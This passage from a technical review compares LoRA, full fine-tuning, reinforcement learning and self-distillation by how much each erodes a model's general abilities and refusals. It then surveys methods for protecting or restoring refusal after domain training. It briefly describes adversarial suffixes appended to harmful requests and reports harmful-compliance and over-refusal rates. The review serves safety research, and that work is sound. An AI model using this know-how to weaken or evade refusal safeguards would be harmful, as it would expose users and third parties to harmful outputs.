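*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study of the question, compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-answer pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of raw text in another. LoRA preserved other abilities better but did worse on the target domain. This left open whether LoRA would still forget less if it learned as much as full fine-tuning.

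*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post by John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines, shows that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if it is applied to all the layers, including the feed-forward ones, and uses about ten times the learning rate. It falls behind when the dataset exceeds what its small matrices can hold. It also performs worse than full fine-tuning with large batches, and a higher rank doesn't fix that. According to Hugging Face's guide to repeating the experiments, LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning.

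Others have confirmed the main result. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B with little data, again at around ten times the learning rate, although the best rate was somewhat lower at low ranks. On a clinical note-writing task, Baseten (2025), which sells model hosting, found that ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up.

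The tenfold difference in learning rate also matters for retention. A team that switches to LoRA but keeps its old learning rate will probably undertrain the model and, as a result, see very little forgetting.

Even when LoRA learned about as much as ordinary SFT, it did not reliably preserve instruction-following. In the experiments by Prashant and colleagues, LoRA came within about a point of ordinary SFT on the invented authors and lost almost as many points on IFEval. In Galician, it lost 20 points more than ordinary SFT. With Llama-3-8B on chemistry, however, LoRA lost only 2.9 points on IFEval, compared with 23.3 for ordinary SFT, at similar accuracy (53.3% and 55.8%). The lowest LoRA learning rate they tried was $2\times10^{-4}$ and the next was ten times higher, so a finer search might have found better settings. In the Thinking Machines experiment on company documents, LoRA learned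 less than ordinary SFT and still lost instruction-following.

LoRA seems to preserve refusal somewhat better than full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that it cut harmful compliance after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 3.7%. But full fine-tuning with well-chosen settings reached 4.6%, so most of the improvement didn't require LoRA. The LoRA model also scored seven points lower on harmless prompts than the model trained with default settings. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA protected refusal less well as the amount of training data grew. The main reason to use LoRA is therefore that it costs less.

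### Finding the settings

Vishnubhotla and colleagues pick the most accurate version of each model, which is a sensible way to measure current practice. However, choosing a model this way can lose more performance elsewhere than it gains on the target task. On chemistry, Joshi and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy alone gained 2.2 more points on the task and lost another 7.1 on average elsewhere.

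A team can instead set a limit on acceptable losses before it starts, and pick the most accurate model that stays within it. To avoid testing every combination, Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest batch size and a middling learning rate, then trying lower rates if average retention has fallen by more than two points and higher ones if it hasn't. The team then tries a larger batch at the best rate. When they applied this method to their own results, it needed four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam it chose a setting whose combined score was 2.7 points below the best.

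They also found that using only three tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and refusal, led to the same choice of settings as using all nine. A team that cares about instruction-following should add IFEval and set a separate limit for it, since the average can stay high while the IFEval score falls. Monitoring the training run can't replace these tests, because neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the destructive runs from the harmless ones.

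## Do reinforcement learning and self-generated data forget less?

SFT usually trains a model on answers that someone else wrote. A team can instead have the model write its own answers and reinforce the good ones, which often preserves much more of the model's general ability at similar accuracy on the new task. There is less evidence on refusal, and the approach works badly when the model can't yet produce a good answer.

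### Less forgetting at similar accuracy

Most of these experiments use a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. For each prompt $x$, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each answer $y$ a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In the simplest version, an answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average. If two of five answers are correct, each correct one gets 0.6 and each wrong one gets −0.4. Training then minimises

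$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. This makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less so. The SFT loss contains the same logarithm, but its answers come from a fixed dataset and all count equally.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, using both reinforcement learning and SFT. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. With reinforcement learning, the average score on six tests of older abilities, including IFEval, hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT, higher accuracy on the new task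 came with large losses in older abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained four Llama and Qwen instruct models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on one of three tasks: following IFEval-style instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation combining given numbers into a target. For SFT, they kept only the correct answers written by a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They measured the average drop on five other tests: the two remaining tasks, competition mathematics, and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The table gives this drop in percentage points for the two larger models. Negative values are improvements.

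| Model and method | Instructions: gain | Drop elsewhere | MMLU: gain | Drop elsewhere | Countdown: gain | Drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 38.5 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

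GRPO improved performance less than SFT when the models were trained on instructions, but much more when they were trained on Countdown. It barely reduced performance on other tasks, except in Llama trained on instructions. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, was 41.6% before training, 0.0% after SFT on Countdown and 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown.

The losses from SFT look larger than necessary. Joshi and colleagues trained a Llama model of the same size on MMLU-style questions and gained 12 points with no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues used an even lower learning rate for their larger models, so the learning rate alone doesn't explain the difference.

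The safety scores appear only inside the averages, which can hide a loss of refusal. If both safety scores fell by 10 points, gains of about 7 points on each of the other three tests would keep the average roughly the same.

### How far the model moves

To explain the gap, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, measured only on prompts from the new task:

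$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Their cleanest evidence comes from a toy problem small enough for hundreds of runs per method. They first trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into even and odd and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the network could reach a perfect score in many ways.

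In this toy problem, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and reinforcement learning and SFT fell on the same curve. In the language models, it explained 71%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the toy problem. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that weight distance didn't identify destructive runs.

The team then picked the fully correct SFT labels that were closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. In the toy problem, forgetting therefore depended on the choice of answers rather than the algorithm. Nobody can calculate the ideal answers this way for a language model, because there are far too many possible replies.

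A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly half the time and otherwise gives one of three correct answers, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This distribution has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.5)$, or 0.69, from the original, and no other fully correct distribution is closer. If a dataset always contains the rarest correct answer, SFT pulls the model towards giving only that answer. The resulting distribution would also be fully correct, but its divergence from the original would be $\ln(1/0.05)$, or 3.00.

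This argument uses KL(new‖old), but KL(old‖new) was the best predictor of forgetting. The difference matters little in the toy problem, where KL(new‖old) explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship in their own models, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In the two small models for which they give figures, reinforcement learning produced the lowest divergence and the least forgetting on every task. Across tasks, though, KL divergence can be a very poor guide to forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B had a divergence of 70.6 after learning Countdown through reinforcement learning, yet its other scores rose slightly. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a divergence of only 3.0 after training on its own MMLU answers, but it lost 14 points elsewhere. The team estimated each divergence from just 100 examples, which adds noise.

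Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a stronger result from a more uniform comparison in *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 23 datasets of equal size. The further a dataset moved the model, the more its scores fell on five tests outside mathematics (rank correlation −0.85).

KL divergence therefore looks useful for comparing runs on the same model and similar data, and a team can measure it without the original training data. It is a poor basis for a general safety limit because none of these studies examined its relationship to refusal separately, and it measures drift only on the new task's prompts.

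### Why fresh answers matter

GRPO usually differs from SFT in three ways: the model generates its own training answers, it learns from bad answers as well as good ones, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. The penalty does not seem to be the main reason GRPO forgets less. Chen and colleagues got similar trade-offs without it in every case except Llama trained on instructions, and Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models without any KL penalty.

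Most of the retention came from on-policy data rather than from learning from bad answers. In the chemistry experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from good and bad answers written by other models behaved like SFT. The choice of algorithm affected how much the models learned. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. Llama gained 7.5 points on Countdown with REINFORCE, compared with 60.4 with GRPO, but lost nothing on other tasks.

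This result is surprising given what each method minimises. SFT minimises KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the target, so it should retain old behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(model‖target), which lets a model cover only part of the target distribution.

Chen and colleagues resolve this with a simulation in which bell curves stand for behaviours. The target has an old hump centred at −3 with 75% of the probability and a new hump centred at 3.5 with 25%. They trained the model until its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old hump it had lost.

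When the model started with a single peak near the old one, SFT forgot slightly less, as is usually expected. The overlap fell by 0.64 with SFT's objective and by 0.70 with reinforcement learning's. The result reversed when the model started with two peaks, one at −3.5 with 75% of the probability and one at 0.5 with 25%. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak to 3.5 and left the first largely intact. SFT stretched the second peak and took probability from the first, whose overlap fell by 0.12.

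Language models can already respond in many ways, so the second case is probably more realistic. But when the team placed the new hump 4 to 6 units from the model's second hump, instead of 3, reinforcement learning began to forget as well. The humps also represent different outputs in one situation, so the simulation doesn't show what happens to refusals when the training prompts are about something else.

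Reinforcement learning generates new answers at every step, which is slow. Chen and colleagues tried a faster schedule in which two Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each epoch and then trained on the correct ones with SFT. The models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. When the answers were generated only once, before training, forgetting was still severe.

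Koh and colleagues had more success with answers the model wrote only once. They trained a model on the same mathematics problems with three kinds of answers: long reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1, R1's final solutions without the reasoning, and the model's own solutions, checked for correctness. Training on its own solutions improved the model's mathematics and preserved its coding ability, while training on the long traces gave the worst results on both. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of $1\times10^{-4}$ for their small models, which may be why they saw so much forgetting.

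### Does reinforcement learning preserve refusal?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as correct mathematics or working code, can improve a model without weakening its refusals. Their theory treats each reply as following one of several paths $r$. A path has some chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and some chance $s(r)$ of being safe. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model multiplies each path's original probability by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results. The change in the safety rate is then at most

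$$\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where both quantities come from the original model. If safety and task success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate doesn't change.

Independence fails where domain work overlaps with refusal. For example, a hospital might reward correct answers about dangerous doses when the original model refuses such a question 90% of the time and answers correctly the other 10%. Here, refusals count as safe and answers as unsafe. With a penalty of $\beta=0.5$, answers get a weight of 7.39 and refusals a weight of 1, so the refusal rate falls to 55%, the same 35-point drop that the formula gives. The team also derives a worst-case bound for such situations, but here it is 1.17, which is uninformative because a rate can't change by more than 1. Their runs used penalties of 0.001 or less, which would allow much larger changes.

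Independence is more plausible for mathematics, where no reply to a harmful request earns a reward. But the theorem finds the best reply to each prompt separately, as if training on one prompt couldn't affect the reply to another. On that assumption, SFT on mathematics couldn't weaken refusal either, but in practice it often does, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem.

Cho and colleagues sent 1,418 harmful requests from five tests to six models trained by reinforcement learning and two trained by SFT, and compared each with its starting model. On average, compliance with these requests fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 after SFT. However, three of the six reinforcement learning models did not start from instruct models. The improvement came from two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests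 in the largest test before this training.

The results for instruct models are less favourable. The table pools all five tests.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 14.5% |
| | Reinforcement learning on code | 15.2% |
| | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 9.8% |
| | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 13.8% |
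| | SFT on reasoning (OpenThinker) | 25.0% |
| | SFT on reasoning (s1.1) | 44.1% |

All three reinforcement learning models in the table became somewhat more compliant. The four-point rise in the 32-billion-weight model is more than three standard errors, so Cho and colleagues understate the effect when they call it "negligible". That rise is still far smaller than the rises of 15 and 34 points after SFT.

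The s1.1 result is a clear case of reasoning training weakening refusal. The 32-billion-parameter model answered more than four times as many harmful requests as the model it was trained from, although Harmon and colleagues found that it had forgotten only 3.9 points of knowledge.

This doesn't prove that SFT was the cause, because other developers had built the two SFT models with different data and trained them to reason at length. Reinforcement learning may have preserved refusal partly by changing the models less. Cho and colleagues cite earlier work by Kassianik and Karbasi and by Huang and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning can erode refusals too. All the test prompts asked the model to think step by step and left out the usual system message, so the rates may differ in a real product. None of the tests measured over-refusal.

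### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't easily grade a letter to a patient. On-policy distillation replaces the reward with a second model, called the teacher. The model in training, or student, writes an answer, and the teacher calculates how probable it finds each token. The loss is

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

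which is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token adds $\ln 10$, or 2.30, and training makes it less probable. If they agree, it adds nothing. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives a whole answer a single score.

What the student model learns depends on the teacher. Thinking Machines used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher to raise the specialised model's IFEval score from 79% to 83%, and a model pretrained for safety could teach refusal. But to teach a domain this way, a team needs a model that already performs well in it.

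Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way around that requirement. Their teacher is the same model with an expert's answer in its prompt:

1. The student receives only the question $x$ and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the question and the expert's answer $c$, with an instruction to respond in its own way. It then calculates probabilities for the tokens in the student's answer.
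3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The objective is

$$L_{\text{SD}}(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The experiments used the KL divergence in the opposite direction from this formula because it worked best.

The method works only if seeing the expert's answer makes the model a good teacher. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tool-use tasks unaided and all of them when shown a worked answer. With the worked answer, it also stayed closer to the original model than a model trained by SFT did (a KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26).

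Self-distillation beat SFT on chemistry, tool use and medicine, with no significant loss on six tests of older abilities. SFT followed by a recovery stage, like the one in the Thinking Machines experiment, regained only part of what the model had lost. Self-distillation also helped a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, learn from medical answers that included no reasoning. SFT on these answers lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its replies by almost a third. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its replies by about a tenth.

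Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", even though it was given no text to refer to. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens of each answer fixed this. Refusal depends heavily on those tokens, so the same fix might help preserve it, but the tests of older abilities didn't include refusal.

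### When the model can't write a good answer

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model has a 0.1% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of 64 answers has about a 6% chance of including a correct one. When all 64 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. A fact that appeared after pretraining, such as the name of a new employee, is an extreme case because the model may never guess it.

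Self-distillation should do better, since the teacher is given the answer and can raise the probability of words the student didn't generate. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with questions about natural disasters in 2025, none of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could answer beforehand. Self-distillation reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for SFT and 9% for continued pretraining on the articles. On questions that used the facts indirectly, self-distillation scored 98% and SFT 80%.

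Zhu, An and colleagues got almost the opposite result in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026). They trained three models on recent news that was new to the models. The columns give percentages before training, after SFT and after self-distillation.

| Model | News: before | SFT | Self-distillation | IFEval: before | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 | 36.8 | 10.3 | 53.3 | 43.4 | 35.1 |
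| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0 | 35.5 | 7.8 | 41.1 | 27.3 | 23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 48.3 | 5.8 | 54.0 | 47.8 | 50.1 |

The models learned little from self-distillation, and the two Qwen models lost more instruction-following ability with it than with SFT. Zhu and colleagues think the main problem is the student's early errors. For example, if the student names the wrong country, the teacher has to predict the rest of a sentence that is already false, so its probabilities are poor training targets.

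The way each study chose its training settings may explain part of the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues searched for good settings for each method they compared, while Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for all of them. Those shared settings seem to have suited self-distillation poorly on Llama, whose tool-use accuracy fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. A team using self-distillation to teach a model new facts may need to tune the settings for that method.

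Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the teacher but training on the expert's answer instead of the student's. At each token of that answer, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, so reasonable alternatives keep some probability. This taught the news about as well as SFT did, but without on-policy data most of the advantage in retention disappeared, and IFEval scores ended within three points of SFT's.

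Self-distillation works poorly for small models, even on familiar subjects, because they are poor teachers. On chemistry, Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation trailed SFT at 3 billion parameters but led by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Koh and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on science, tool use and medicine. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 52.2% with SFT but only to 44.1% with self-distillation. When they asked the small models to rewrite worked answers in their own words, only about 60% of the rewrites were correct.

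They solve this by having a slightly larger model from the same family rewrite the expert answers, discarding rewrites with wrong final answers, and using the rest for ordinary SFT. Accuracy rose to 56.4%, and the average over 14 tests of older abilities fell by about one point, compared with 2.3 points for SFT on the original answers. Rewrites by newer and much larger models produced lower accuracy on average, apparently because their style was further from the student's. The method is practical for a team that wants a small model, but the 14 tests didn't include refusal.

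In a theoretical paper from the same month, *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) explain how self-distillation could preserve old skills and why it might miss rare ones. They represent reasoning as a walk through a network of statements, where a few key steps connect clusters of similar statements. The teacher's hint contains only the key steps, so self-distillation changes the probabilities only there, while SFT changes them at every step of the example. They prove that in this model self-distillation preserves earlier tasks, whereas SFT gradually eliminates old routes that conflict with the new ones.

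The proof assumes that related tasks never require different key steps from the same statement. Teaching a model to answer questions it used to refuse would break this assumption, because the old and new behaviour take different key steps from the same question.

Uemura and Suzuki also prove that self-distillation can fail to teach a key step if the original model rarely reaches it, and that the training needed grows in proportion to how rare the step is. The model can still score well on complete problems by solving them in other ways, but fail when it has to continue from a point beyond the missing step. A team would notice this only if some of its test questions started partway through a problem.

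## Can refusal be protected during training or restored afterwards?

A model can keep most of its refusals through domain training, and a specialised model that has lost them can regain many within seconds, without further training. Protecting or restoring refusals may also make a model refuse more harmless requests, but several of these experiments measured this poorly or not at all. Results also vary so much between models that a patch that helps one can make another worse.

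### Keeping training away from the refusal directions

Refusal seems to depend on a small set of directions in a model's activations, so a team can try to protect it by penalising training for changing them. The method in *RefusalGuard* freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations instead. At each chosen layer, an edit turns the activation $h$ into $\tilde h$. Before training, the researchers find several refusal directions in the original model and build a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of a vector lying along them. The loss is then

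$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2$$

with the second term added up over the edited layers. Suppose an edit moves an activation 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units in an unrelated one. The penalty is $9\lambda$, and the 4 units cost nothing.

The penalty is computed only on domain examples, but it can still protect refusal on harmful requests because every edit at a given layer combines the same few trained directions. If training turns those directions away from the refusal directions, no request can cause an edit along the refusal directions at that layer.

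The table shows results after training on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The middle columns give harmful compliance on three public tests.

| Model | Method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | 42.0% | 39.0% | 46.0% | 78.0% |
| | RefusalGuard | 5.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 36.0% | 34.0% | 39.0% | 81.0% |
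| | RefusalGuard | 3.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 79.3% |

After training on medical exam questions with the penalty, Llama's rates were 4% to 5% and its medical accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% for LoRA.

The LoRA runs look unusually destructive, which makes the other method look better by comparison. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GSM8K training raised the same Llama model's rate of harmful replies only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Gentler LoRA settings might therefore have protected refusal about as well as the other method. The mathematics results also include no scores from before training, so it isn't clear how much either method taught the models. And the paper defines exact match as stricter than accuracy but reports higher exact-match scores on GSM8K, which shouldn't be possible. None of the experiments tested over-refusal.

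A separate experiment varied the penalty strength, $\lambda$, on Llama. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 cut harmful compliance from 41% to 12% and lowered the task score only from 78.1 to 77.2. At 0.5, harmful compliance fell to 7%, matching the original model, but the task score dropped to 74.9.

### Editing the finished weights

A team that has already trained its model can try to restore refusal by editing the weights. SafeLoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) projects the LoRA update onto a "safety subspace" derived from the difference between the instruct model's weights and the base model's. The projection discards any part of the update outside that subspace, which may include some of what the model learned about the domain, so SafeLoRA needs the kind of accuracy-based comparison that Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend.

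RESTA, proposed by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria in 2024, adds a weight difference to the specialised model. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, describe the calculation as

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{domain}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where $\theta_{\text{unsafe}}$ is a copy of the instruct model that has lost its refusals. The arithmetic is the same as in grafting, but RESTA's difference is meant to contain only safety.

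Chhabra and colleagues edit at most two weight matrices in a single layer. Their method, SPECTRA, has five steps:

1. Compute the refusal direction $r$ in the original instruct model.
2. Find the layer where the specialised model's own refusal direction has the most effect. Fine-tuning can move it, as it did from layer 31 to layer 21 in a medical version of Gemma 2.
3. Run harmful prompts through the specialised model and record the outputs of two matrices in that layer, one in the attention part and one in the feed-forward part.
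4. Find the directions that account for most of those outputs, using singular value decomposition. These define the subspace that is active on harmful prompts, and the matrix $\Pi$ projects onto it.
5. Replace each matrix $W$ with

   $$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top}\,\Pi\, W$$

If the matrix used to produce the output $h$, it now produces

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r$$

The edit therefore amplifies any refusal signal the output already has inside the subspace. For example, if $r$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.07, a signal of 2 becomes 2.14. A harmless request should produce little signal, so the edit should barely change the output. The edit also can't restore a signal that fine-tuning has removed completely.

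The original model's refusal direction protected the medical Llama 2 against adversarial suffixes better than the specialised model's did. These suffixes are strings that an attacker searches for and adds to a request. Chhabra and colleagues tested both directions, using a simpler edit without the subspace. The suffixes succeeded 31% of the time before the edit, 25% with the specialised model's direction and 4% with the original's. The original direction may have worked better because it responded much more selectively to harmful prompts, as measured inside the model at the last token before the reply.

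The full method's subspace is less restrictive than the description suggests, keeping 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions for the medical and financial Llama 2 models and 3,096 for the legal one.

The next table gives percentages before and after the repair. For medicine and law, domain accuracy is the average of two tests; for finance, it is the score on a single test. The last column is the change in the refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, in percentage points.

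| Specialised model | Plain harmful requests answered | Adversarial suffixes | Harmful domain requests answered | Domain accuracy | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | 59.6 → 59.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, legal | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 46.8 → 46.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, financial | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 | 66.7 → 70.0 | +0.1 |
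| Gemma 2, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | 74.0 → 74.0 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, financial | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | 68.0 → 66.7 | +1.3 |

All three Llama 2 models already refused every plain harmful request before the repair, so there was nothing to restore on that test. Much of their improvement was on the adversarial tests. The table has no scores for the original chat models, which may also have been vulnerable to these attacks. Some of the gain could therefore be new protection rather than protection that specialisation had removed.

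The domain requests are more relevant to a company. The Gemma 2 model fine-tuned on finance answered about 102 of 142 harmful financial requests before the repair and 10 afterwards, with little loss of accuracy. For the Llama 2 model fine-tuned on finance, the number fell only from 12 to 10. The team tuned the strength and the size of the subspace for each model, so a company would have to do the same and test the result on new requests.

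The over-refusal results are reassuring only for ordinary questions. Few Alpaca instructions resemble harmful requests, so the test wouldn't show whether the medical model had stopped answering legitimate questions about overdoses. The effect on instruction-following is also unclear. On a test of whether models still follow earlier instructions later in a conversation, two of the five repaired models improved and three got worse, one from 29% to 13%. Judging by the percentages, the test had fewer than 70 questions, and all the models scored poorly before the repair.

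### One patch for many public models

Companies often download a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, without knowing what data it was trained on. Han and Takahashi tried to repair such models with a patch made once for each original instruct model. At each layer, the patch adds

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

where $v$ is that layer's difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. This resembles the edit by Chhabra and colleagues without the restriction to a subspace. A team can save the patch as a LoRA file and attach or remove it at will. For the small models, computing the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

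The tests covered 20 public models from four families, including models for coding, cybersecurity and calling software tools. The table converts their scores to harmful-compliance and over-refusal rates, so lower is better throughout. The columns for fine-tuned and patched models show averages.

| Original model (number of derivatives) | Harmful compliance: original | Fine-tuned | Patched | Over-refusal: original | Fine-tuned | Patched |
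|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (8) | 44.2 | 49.1 | 40.7 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (4) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (4) | 35.4 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 64.9 | 68.7 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (4) | 45.0 | 47.3 | 41.7 | 55.4 | 58.9 | 66.5 |

In every family, the patch reduced harmful compliance and increased over-refusal. For the largest model, it reduced harmful compliance by 5.6 points, increased over-refusal by 7.6 points, and lowered the score for knowledge and reasoning by 2.5 points.

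Two of the four families hadn't become more compliant on average. The Qwen3-1.7B derivatives refused harmless requests 20 points more often than the original model, so strengthening refusal was the wrong repair for them. These averages don't isolate the effect of specialisation, because some makers had deliberately weakened refusal in their models and the first row counts the Llama base model as a derivative. Excluding the base model would lower that row's average rise in harmful compliance from five points to about three.

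Han and Takahashi also applied RESTA to the eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives. It reduced harmful compliance by 5.9 points, compared with 8.5 for their own patch, but it lowered over-refusal by 1.6 points, while their patch raised it by 2.1. SafetyLock, which alters activations while the model runs, reduced harmful compliance about as much as RESTA but raised over-refusal by 13.8 points.

Three of the eight Llama derivatives scored lower overall after the patch, partly because of the harmless prompts used to compute $v$. The standard set included prompts from the over-refusal and knowledge tests, and subtracting their average pushed the models away from answering such prompts. When Alpaca instructions replaced them, over-refusal in one Llama model fell by 1.2 points rather than rising by 4.8. In a Qwen model, over-refusal fell by 4.5 points rather than rising by 4.2, but harmful compliance fell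 by 1.6 points instead of 4.6.

Differences this small are hard to trust because the scoring was noisy. All three language models judging the replies agreed on only 22.4% of them, and using one judge instead of the majority vote could reverse the sign of the safety result. The majority also labelled a straightforward reply about the age of Pikachu, a cartoon character, as a refusal.

### Repair methods under one protocol

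Researchers usually test a repair on a model they have damaged themselves and score it with their own judge. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) used the SafeTune library to compare methods on the same models and tests. They fine-tuned four instruct models for one epoch on up to five kinds of data, which gave 16 combinations. The refusal rate, averaged over seven tests of harmful requests, fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Mathematics data lowered the rate by at most 5.6 points. Medical and legal data lowered it by between 16 and 36 points in the two Llama models, and code lowered it by 64.5 points in the smaller Llama but only 0.3 in Qwen3-4B.

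The next table compares three repairs. Task arithmetic adds the weight change that extra preference tuning produced in a copy of the instruct model. SafeGrad repeats the domain training, starting from the instruct model, and removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety. Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the finished model to make harmful answers less likely. All figures are average refusal rates on harmful requests.

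| Model and domain data | Original model | After fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

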